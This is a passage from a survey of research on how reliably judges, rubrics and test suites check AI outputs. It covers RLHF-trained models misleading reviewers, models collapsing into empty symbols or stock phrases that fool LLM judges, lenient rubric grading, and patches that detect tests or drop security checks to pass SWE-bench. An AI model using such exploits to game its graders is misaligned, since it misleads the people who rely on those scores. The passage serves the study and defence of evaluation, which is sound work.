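Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that much of this effect may come from faults in the training setup. The reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of these excerpts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

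Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and its reward model the full passages. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

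Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say many companies with less computing power than the leading labs may also have to shorten long texts in training. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. The critics object that the original paper mentioned neither choice.

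The critics reran only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human study. They don't dispute that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They found shortened problem descriptions in about 30 percent of the programming tasks, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. That result is therefore the stronger evidence that training can make people worse at catching errors.

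In the reading experiment, the model usually couldn't find the right answer without the passage, and its reward model couldn't recognize one, so training could only make its answers more persuasive. When both had the passage, the model could earn a higher reward by answering correctly. The reliability of human review therefore depends on whether reviewers have the evidence they need, as well as how much time they spend.

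### Stronger models make errors that judges miss

A judge can also miss more errors when it judges a different model, even if nobody trained that model against it. When Zhou and colleagues had models judge each other's mathematics solutions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 percent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 83 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

The stronger model's mistakes were not just on harder problems. For this comparison, the researchers used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution. They also found no consistent relationship between a problem's difficulty and how well a judge rejected wrong solutions to it.

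Weak and strong models made different kinds of mistakes. Weak models often contradicted themselves. A strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looked sound. The researchers had another language model look for surface-level errors such as self-contradictions, and it found fewer in stronger models' work.

Suppose a weak model makes 70 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones, and a judge catches 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones, or 66 of the 100. A better model makes the same 30 subtle errors but only 10 obvious ones, so the judge catches 12 of 40, or 30 percent. The judge is as good as before at catching each kind of error, and it passes fewer wrong answers, 28 instead of 34. But anyone who still relies on the 66 percent figure will greatly overestimate how many of the better model's errors the judge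 catches.

A better judge doesn't necessarily solve this. When strong models wrote the solutions, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Filtering out the solutions the judge rejected raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points with either judge. Filtering helped more when weaker models wrote the solutions. On one set of problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points, but by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions.

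*Checking the Checkers* reports that judges rejected 49 percent of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent in the easiest quarter. Judges often solve a problem themselves and compare the results, so a judge that gets a hard problem wrong may reject a correct solution.

### A more accurate judge, a less reliable reward

Even with an answer key, someone may have to judge whether an answer means the same thing as the one in the key. A program that compares text can reject "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that use hand-written rules to compare mathematical answers. More than 99 percent of the answers the programs accepted were right, but the programs also rejected an average of 14 percent of right answers.

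Language models were better than the rules at recognizing right answers in unfamiliar forms. The researchers therefore checked answers with the rules first, then used a language model to recheck any that were rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this combination averaged 57.3 percent on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 percent when the reward came only from the rules.

The researchers then fine-tuned the judge to make it more accurate. The judge did better on a fixed set of answers, but after about 450 steps of training a model against it, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's estimate of the true share of correct answers did not. The model had learned to submit lone symbols or long strings of meaningless text. The model's accuracy fell, and training eventually collapsed. No such failure occurred with the rules alone or with the less accurate judge.

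The researchers tried 13 kinds of fake answer on a range of judges to see how common such weaknesses were. The table shows some of the results. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. Both were measured on ordinary answers that the rules had rejected. *Generative* judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while *discriminative* judges give only the verdict.

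| Judge | Type | Precision | Recall | Accepts an empty symbol | Accepts gibberish | Accepts a bare assertion of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B judge | Generative | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| The same judge, fine-tuned | Generative | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
| General-Verifier | Generative | 0.90 | 0.86 | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| xVerify-0.5B | Discriminative | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
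| xVerify-3B | Discriminative | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The fixed set consisted of answers from models that were trying to solve the problems. A judge's accuracy on mistakes in real attempts is weak evidence of how it will treat a lone symbol, which hardly any solver making a real attempt would submit. The researchers also passed an answer if either the rules or the judge accepted it, so the rules could not block answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

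A discriminative judge is probably harder to fool because it doesn't write any reasoning for the answer to influence. If an answer claims that someone has already checked it, a generative judge may accept the claim and base its explanation on it. Huang and colleagues also trained a model against a discriminative judge and saw no reward hacking. But the xVerify judges were trained on about 190,000 examples, so part of their advantage may come from their training data.

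The rates at which the judges accepted fake answers don't fully explain why the fine-tuned judge failed in training and the original didn't. The original judge accepted an empty symbol almost as often as the fine-tuned judge did, and gibberish about twice as often, yet the model never exploited it. The model may not have come across a working trick often enough to learn it. In that case, with a longer run or a different random seed, it could have learned to exploit the original judge too.

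### Judges that accept almost empty answers

GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used to estimate the truth, has a similar weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested language models as judges on ten nearly empty answers, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase introducing an explanation that never comes. GPT-4o accepted some of the punctuation up to 35 percent of the time. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B accepted one stock phrase 60 to 90 percent of the time. *Checking the Checkers* reports average false-accept rates over these answers of 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B, 66.8 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 6.0 percent for OpenAI's o1. It also reports that larger judges were not reliably safer.

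These judges are all far behind today's best models, so the rates may no longer be typical. The type of error still matters because it is the opposite of the one Zhou and colleagues described, in which strong models produced wrong solutions that looked right. These answers don't resemble solutions at all, so an evaluator testing a judge with realistic mistakes would never include them, but a model can happen to produce them during training. In one run against a vulnerable judge, 94 percent of the model's outputs became a single stock phrase.

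The same project trained judges on cut-off answers labeled as wrong, which lowered the false-accept rate on the known tricks to about 0.1 percent. The researchers tested this remedy only on fixed answers. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained models against a judge before and after hardening it. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, five of ten training runs against the unhardened judge on a set of mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The runs differed only in their random seeds, which supports the idea that chance plays a large part in whether a model finds a flaw.

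To harden the judge, the researchers searched for inputs that fooled it and fine-tuned it to reject them. The average number of false accepts during training fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, presumably because a few collapsed runs had raised the original average. Hardening prevented all eight collapses the researchers had seen across two datasets.

A fresh search then found new inputs that the hardened judges accepted 8.75 to 31 percent of the time. Hardening had worked against a model that came across flaws by trial and error, but not against a search designed to find them. Similarly, in a prover-verifier game, the verifier becomes robust only to the opponents it was trained against. The training results also cover only one pairing of model and judge, so they don't show how well hardening would work against a more capable model.

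Having the judge reason more carefully may help less than it appears to. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu et al., 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't. According to *Checking the Checkers*, models exploited the non-reasoning judges at every size tested. Models trained against the reasoning judges did well with the stronger "gold" judge that the researchers used as their standard of quality, but they did so by fooling it too. If the researchers had trusted the gold judge, they would have concluded that the training had worked. These models' answers also won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

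### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

For open-ended work, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria the judge marks as met divided by the total weight. This makes the judgment more specific, but the reward can be wrong because the judge credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or because the answer meets the criteria and is still bad.

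In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the judge's mistakes separately from flaws in the rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) giving the reward. To find the judge's mistakes, they had a panel of three leading models apply the same rubrics to the same answers. To find flaws in the rubrics, they asked the panel which answers were better, with and without the rubric.

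Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so the true share of wrong credits may be higher.

| Domain and judge | Verdicts that wrongly credited a criterion, before training | Newly credited criteria that were wrong, during training | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) |
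|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 10.3% | 39% → 65% | −2.26 |
| Medical, strong judge | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | 19.8% | 63% → 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

The second column counts mistakes among all verdicts, while the third counts them only among new credits. Even a judge with random errors would wrongly credit some new criteria at each checkpoint. The share of new credits that are wrong can also rise because the model runs out of real improvements. But the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had leveled off, so wrong credits were accumulating. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed almost the same rise in the medical domain.

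A separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians confirmed the decline. With the weak medical judge, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end.

The judges' mistakes were ordinary. In 36 percent of more than 53,000 cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In another 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left incomplete. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The model seems to have learned to produce more answers that a lenient examiner would pass, without needing a strange trick such as an empty answer.

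*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how quickly models find such leniency by planting eight biases in rubric judges. According to *Checking the Checkers*, models began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Models took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task. An auditing agent that examined the training runs without knowing about the judge flagged all six cases.

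### What a stronger judge did not fix

In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong judge mostly applied the rubrics correctly, but the answers got worse overall. In the medical run, the three panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

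The rubrics may have encouraged this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Only 8.6 percent went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or check that something was absent. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind but fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent, for the second. Its answers also got longer and contained more false claims.

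This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether changing the weights would improve the answers. Except for the larger models, they trained only one model for each combination of domain and judge. The panel's verdicts on individual criteria agreed with those of human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but its members are language models and may share blind spots with the judges they were evaluating.

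*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) directly tested one possible cause, adding up points. Suppose telling a patient to call an ambulance is worth 10 points, and each of ten other pieces of advice is worth 2. An answer that leaves out the ambulance but includes eight of the others scores 16, while one that includes the ambulance and two others scores 14. In one real case, the trained model wrote more than 2,000 characters before it first mentioned calling emergency services.

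With this kind of scoring, the model covered more of the rubric, but its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on physicians' criteria that it hadn't trained on. The researchers then grouped the criteria and gave the model credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss without changing the criteria's wording. Shortening the answers recovered almost none of it, so length was not the main problem in this case.

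## Audits that attack test suites on purpose

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It doesn't need a judge, so a persuasive explanation can't change the outcome. But a test suite covers only the cases someone thought to include.

Much of the evidence on how many wrong programs this lets through comes from SWE-bench and its successors, collections of programming tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the check. Each task starts from an *issue*, a problem that someone reported in an open-source project and its developers later fixed. The AI system gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and submits a *patch*, a set of changes to that code. The patch must pass two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code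 and passes on the developers' fixed version. The second passes on both and is meant to catch patches that break something else.

The *reference patch*, which many papers call the gold patch, is the developers' own fix. It shows one right way to solve the task, and auditors use it to find out what a program should do on inputs the tests don't cover.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an input that would have exposed wrong patches but was missing from the tests. One issue concerned how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The reference patch first converts the password to text, because the Python function that starts the program accepts only text for such settings. The tests only tried a password that was already text, so 25 submitted patches that left out the conversion passed. Developers usually write such tests to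 confirm that their own fix works, and have no reason to look for inputs that would expose someone else's plausible but wrong fix.

### An attack on 49 tasks

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often a deliberate attacker could get a wrong patch past the tests. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experts had screened for quality, and had four steps:

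1. The attacker, a language model, gets the issue, the tests that the fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, which it must not reproduce. It proposes up to three patches that should pass without solving the issue.
2. The benchmark's own software tests the patches that the attacker is fairly confident in.
3. A comparison of the text removes any passing patch that is really the reference patch.
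4. Another model writes a script that runs the remaining patches and the reference patch on 6 to 12 inputs and compares the results.

A task counts as vulnerable if a passing patch behaves differently from the reference patch on at least one input.

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, lacked the last two steps and reported that 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6 percent) were vulnerable. On three of these, the attacker had passed only by submitting the reference patch, so the revised version, from November, lowered the figure to 11 tasks (22.4 percent). Many of the other patches detected the test instead of fixing the problem. One applied the right settings only when the file names matched those in the test.

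The attacker in that run was Claude Sonnet 4. Rajan then repeated the attack with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the reference patch and three times without it.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch that behaves differently | Tasks where it differs on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
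| Sonnet 5.5 without the excerpt, average of three runs | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same every time. Rajan concludes that such a rate "describes the tests and the attacker together", and that auditors should name the attacker and repeat the attack. Each of the three runs in the second row found 28 or 29 vulnerable tasks, but 35 of the 49 tasks were vulnerable in at least one run. A single run therefore gives only a lower limit on the number of tasks with an exploitable false accept.

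The third row is more realistic in one respect, because a model in training doesn't normally see the reference patch. Without the excerpt, the attacker also submitted the reference patch more often, in 28 of its 91 passing patches, even though it was told to avoid solving the issue. When a fix is only a line or two long, it may be the shortest patch that passes. The attacker may also have memorized the fix during training. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could recall the reference patch or exact details of the description for at least some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

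The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rates may not hold for the whole benchmark.

### When a different result is not a wrong one

A patch can behave differently from the reference patch and still be right, because the issue may leave some behavior open or the developers may have changed something else at the same time. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier audit, called PatchDiff, whose researchers examined 77 patches that had passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference patch. They could not decide whether 51 were right, and judged 22 wrong and 4 right.

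The last column of the table above is Rajan's stricter measure, which counts a difference only if it appears on an input stated in the issue. This leaves out many harmless differences, but also some real exploits. For example, one of Sonnet 4's patches worked only with the database name used in the test, but the script found no difference on any of those inputs. A person who read all of Sonnet 4's passing patches found a clear exploit in 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3 percent), which is between the loose and strict figures. Nobody has done the same for Sonnet 5.5's patches.

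Rajan also looked for signs that AI systems benefit from the weak tests. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, the solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar rated difficulty. Most of this gap arises because the attacker can exploit only tasks on which it can get a patch to pass, and other systems pass those tasks more often too. The gap is still 27.1 points when the exploitable tasks are replaced with all tasks the attacker passed, honestly or not. When Rajan pooled the three runs and compared exploitable tasks only with others the attacker could pass, a statistically significant difference remained (p = 0.014). Rajan calls this effect "real but modest".

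### Wrong patches that had already passed

An attack shows what a test suite can be made to accept. Rajan checked patches by AI agents instructed to solve the task, to find out what suites had accepted in practice.

Some of these patches came from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers kept examples whose patches passed the tests, so the model was trained to imitate every wrong patch that the tests had accepted. Others came from the training data of R2EGym-32B, a similar model, and from the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with tasks and tests written from scratch. Rajan ran the patches alongside the reference patches, and language models then reviewed the differences.

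| Source | Patches compared | Different result on a case the task describes | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B training data | 873 | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2EGym-32B training data | 485 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| DeepSWE leaderboard, five top models | 1,344 | 40.3% | 0.9% |

In the first set, the reviewer, a model, judged 60 patches wrong. One of them dropped two security checks from a login system, and another recognized the random numbers used in the tests and looked up the answers in a table. Most of the other differences from the reference patches were harmless, such as a different order or format, and in 15 cases the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference patch. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 patches wrong. The share of patches judged wrong is therefore 6.4 percent if both models must agree and 10.5 percent if either is enough, but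 no person labeled any of these patches.

The rule for the leaderboard was much stricter. Of the 1,344 patches, 542 gave a different result on a stated requirement. Two models independently flagged the same 47 of these as wrong, and a final review confirmed 12, so at least 0.9 percent of all the patches were wrong. Rajan used a similarly strict procedure on Nvidia's training set Open-SWE-Traces and found 9 wrong patches among 384 (2.3 percent).

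The 57.8 percent attack rate and the false-accept rates of 6.9 and 0.9 percent measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much attacking a suite raises its false-accept rate. The attack rate is the share of tasks on which at least one of several attempts succeeds, while the false-accept rates are shares of patches that had already passed. Even if every task in a benchmark were vulnerable, an agent that solved them all properly would submit no wrong patches.

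DeepSWE allows the fairest comparison, because Rajan attacked that benchmark too. Sonnet 5.5 got two attempts per task, one without seeing the tests and one with them, and found an exploit on 9 of 112 tasks (8 percent). The 12 wrong leaderboard patches came from 8 tasks. Rajan had looked for them only on the 103 tasks that were "not already fixed or excluded". If the nine tasks left out were the exploited ones, which seems likely because 112 minus 9 is 103, then the attack had failed on all eight tasks with wrong patches. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a suite has no false accepts, at least when the attacker gets only two attempts.

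### Why other audits found far more

Yu and colleagues reached a much higher figure by adding tests to SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write tests for code that the original tests never ran. They then had it write plausible but wrong versions of the reference patch, and added tests to reject any version that still passed. Finally, they ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 top-ranked AI agents.

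The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.78 percent. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80 to 62.20 percent, which put it in fifth place. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as errors of logic and 35 as incomplete fixes, such as handling the main case but missing an unusual one. The rejected patches were spread over 251 of the 500 tasks. Without any deliberate attack on the tests, the failure rate was therefore about a fifth if measured by patches, or about half if measured by tasks with at least one wrongly accepted patch.

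*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tailors tests to each submitted patch. An AI agent reads the task and the patch, looks for requirements the patch may violate, and writes tests for them. It keeps a test only if the reference patch passes and the submitted patch fails. A second agent then checks whether the task requires the tested behavior. If so, the submitted patch counts as refuted.

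Across five benchmarks, this process refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4 percent), which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 percent. The refuted share ranged from 7.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6 percent on SWE-Marathon, which had only 28 passing attempts on two tasks. Most of the passing attempts came from DeepSWE, where the share was 43.5 percent, so the 34.4 percent total depends on the mix of benchmarks. DeepSWE uses its own tests, written to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from existing projects.

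One refuted DeepSWE patch was supposed to make a compressed file smaller. The official test checked only the file's length, so the patch cut off the end of the data, leaving a file nobody could open. Another patch gave wrong results when a program assigned a reversed list to itself, a case the tests didn't cover. Reviewers could easily disagree about whether the second error means the patch failed the task.

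Disagreements of this kind probably explain much of the gap between the two audits of DeepSWE, in which Yao and colleagues found 43.5 percent of passing patches wrong and Rajan found 0.9 percent. The audits used different models' patches and slightly different versions of the benchmark. But they seem to have detected differences about equally often, since Rajan also found that 40.3 percent of patches gave a different result on a stated requirement. TestJack accepts one agent's opinion that the difference matters, while Rajan required three model verdicts in a row. The true rate is probably somewhere between the two figures, and neither audit includes the human judgments that would narrow it down.

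If a task only implies a requirement and most models ignore it, TestJack attributes the failure to the task description and doesn't refute the patch. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may ignore even a clear requirement because their training doesn't reward untested behavior. In that case, TestJack overlooks errors that optimization has made common.

Parts of a benchmark other than its tests can also fail. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 219 distinct flaws of eight kinds in ten popular benchmarks for AI agents.

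### Repairing the tests

A false accept can be fixed by adding a test that rejects the wrong patch and still accepts the reference patch. Rajan had Sonnet 4 try to write such tests for the vulnerable tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9 percent) rejected it, so adding them without running them first would have made a known correct answer fail. The causes were ordinary mistakes, such as importing code from the wrong place or expecting the opposite of what the documentation says.

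Rajan's original procedure relied on a language model to judge whether each new test would block the wrong patch. Of the model's 61 positive verdicts that could be settled by running the test, 30 were wrong. In one run, the procedure counted seven of eight vulnerable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Running them also revealed a bookkeeping error that had caused later repair runs to target the wrong patches.

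The results were much better once Rajan accepted a repair only after running it on both patches. A further search had raised the number of wrong patches found in the SWE-agent-LM-32B training data to 324, and 290 of them now have a working test, as do all 12 from the DeepSWE leaderboard. However, each test is known to block only the patch it was written for, so another wrong patch may still pass. Rajan cites a project that repeatedly attacked and repaired Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The project greatly reduced Claude Opus 5's rate of successful attacks, from 69.9 to 12.1 percent, but did not eliminate them.

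Repair by people is slower. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of a benchmark's 731 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing problems an earlier audit had flagged in 200 tasks, or about two hours per task. Whenever they changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. By comparison, Rajan's attacks and checks on the 49 SWE-bench tasks cost $14.36 in model fees.

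Rajan then attacked 100 of the 642 tasks in the repaired benchmark. Sonnet 5.5 got a wrong patch accepted on 23 of them. One of these patches implemented a security option that rejected only the two unsafe values used in the test. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed, but the comparison didn't show whether it was correct.

The engineers were mostly solving a different problem, so this doesn't mean they did poor work. Most of their repairs dealt with unstated requirements and faulty grading software, which cause correct patches to fail. Dan and colleagues list insufficient tests as the main defect in only 34 of the 480 tasks, and they discarded 33 of those because writing new tests wasn't part of the engineers' job.

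Reading a test suite may also reveal fewer gaps than attacking it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the same benchmark before the overhaul and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. For 9.4 percent of all tasks, the problem that experienced engineers named most often was low test coverage. The automated review gave the same result for 4.1 percent. Both figures are well below the 23 percent that Rajan's attack reached after the overhaul, although the auditors were judging whether tasks were broken, not whether anyone could exploit them.

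### What stricter tests reject

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of the tasks. In one task, the tests called a function by a name that wasn't in the issue, so a correct patch failed if it used any other name. OpenAI picked these tasks because its model often failed them, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, about 16 percent of the benchmark would be flawed.

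These false rejects favor a model that has memorized the reference patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one task, the tests required a new option that the issue did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the option from Django's release notes.

Adding tests can make the problem worse, especially when the people writing them work from the reference patch. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests requiring details specific to the reference patch. They corrected these tests before calculating their main results. Yu and colleagues call the resulting 10.6 percent a false-reject rate, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is the share of tasks with a faulty new test. The share of correct patches that such tests would reject could be higher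 or lower.

In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often test suites reject right patches and how often they accept wrong ones. They had AI coding agents write test suites for 619 tasks, then ran each suite on a large collection of right and wrong patches.

| Agent that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Approximate Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
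| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 0.51 |

GPT-5.6-sol's suites were the best at catching wrong patches, but they also rejected half of the correct ones. The more lenient suites separated correct patches from wrong ones better by Youden's J, which gives both kinds of error equal weight. One of GPT-5.6-sol's suites accepted a wrong patch because its test ignored the order of a list of addresses, which the official tests check. It also rejected a correct patch because it required an error message that the issue didn't specify.

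GPT-5.6-sol wrote perfect suites most often, but only 9.21 percent of its suites reproduced the original problem, accepted every right patch and rejected every wrong one. Patches counted as right if they passed the official tests, so a new suite would have lost credit for rejecting a wrong patch that those tests had accepted.

How strict a suite should be depends on its use. In the training experiments with planted errors, models mostly recovered from false rejects, but some false accepts ruined them, which is a reason to prefer the stricter suite for training. But a team that used the same suite to decide which of its programmers' changes to merge would reject half of the good ones.

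### Graders for scientific results

Terminal-Bench-Science checks a scientific result, such as a fitted parameter or a reconstructed map, against what a correct solution should produce. Its graders mostly withstood Rajan's attacks. A quick attack like the one on DeepSWE succeeded on 1 of 67 tasks, and only because the attacker had read the grader's code.

Rajan then gave Sonnet 5.5 up to an hour per task to investigate how the grading might work, build an imitation of the grader and try at least three kinds of attack. It was not allowed to read the tests or tamper with the grading. It failed on all 61 tasks that finished. With one attempt per task, its true success rate could still be nearly 5 percent, and a stronger attacker might do better.

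Rajan did find weaknesses with a different method, which used no language model. It took the correct outputs for 40 tasks and corrupted them in known ways, such as by adding noise, multiplying every number by a constant, shuffling the rows or replacing values with invalid ones. The graders for 35 tasks rejected every clearly wrong output, but the graders for the other five each accepted at least one. One of these was supposed to check where a set of functions reached their minimum, but it checked only the number of rows and the minimum value, so it gave full marks even when all the locations were invalid.

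None of the earlier attacks had succeeded on any of these five tasks. The attackers were trying to pass without doing the science, and these flaws may not help much with that, because most of the output still has to be right. The flaws matter more for an honest solver who gets nearly everything right. One grader accepted a map in which every value was 34 percent too high. Rajan fixed the other four graders but not this one, because only an expert in the field can decide how much error to allow the method.

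## What AI models submit when tests decide the result

An audit can count the wrong patches that pass a test suite without establishing how they were produced. Suppose an AI system submits patches for 100 tasks and 60 pass. Of these, 33 are correct patches the system worked out itself, and another 15 are correct patches it copied from published fixes. The other 12 are wrong. Eight contain unintended errors that no test covers, and the system wrote the other four to pass the tests after failing to solve the problem.

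The 60 percent pass rate greatly overstates the system's skill, since the system can solve only 33 percent of the tasks. But the copied patches are correct, so 48 of the 60 accepted patches (80 percent) are correct. Only four patches are optimized errors.

Copying can do harm later, when a team gives the system more autonomy because of its record, as Bara's framework allows, and then assigns it a bug that nobody has fixed before. The team could predict very little from that record about how well the system will do.

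### Patches that maintainers would not merge

In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, decided whether they would merge AI-generated patches. They reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether each came from a person or an AI system.

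Maintainers can be inconsistent or too strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68 percent of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50 percent. The adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower on average than the models' test scores. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

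The maintainers rejected patches that didn't resolve the issue, broke other code, or fell short of the project's standards, for instance because the code was too verbose. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 4 Opus had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality.

The study establishes a large specification gap, but it doesn't show that the models gamed the tests. Maintainers also turned down about a third of the original human-written patches, which were written before SWE-bench existed and so weren't aimed at passing it. Some complaints were about style, which the tests never measured, and a competent programmer new to the project might well attract the same ones. The study also had no comparison group of models that weren't trained on test results, so it can't separate ordinary errors from those caused by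 optimizing for the tests.

METR cautions that the models got one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally run. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions seemed to be widening by about 10 points a year, but METR considers the evidence weak, and the trend is no longer statistically significant when the comparison is limited to models that were the best available at their release.

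### Right answers that models looked up

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had an auditor model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that in 63 percent of the successful runs, Claude had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one.

Most of those patches were presumably right, since the known fix is usually the one the project adopted. But anyone who used the score to predict how Opus 4.8 would handle a new bug would be badly misled.

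Copying is easiest to measure where a wrong answer can't pass. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, the player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find a secret string of text, the flag. The check compares the submitted string with the right one, so it practically never accepts a wrong answer and would rate very high on checkability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes how the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 such challenges under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. A language model and a program searched every transcript for cheating, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The full version of the paper excludes one model's results under one prompt because the model mostly stopped without trying anything, which leaves 1,495 runs.

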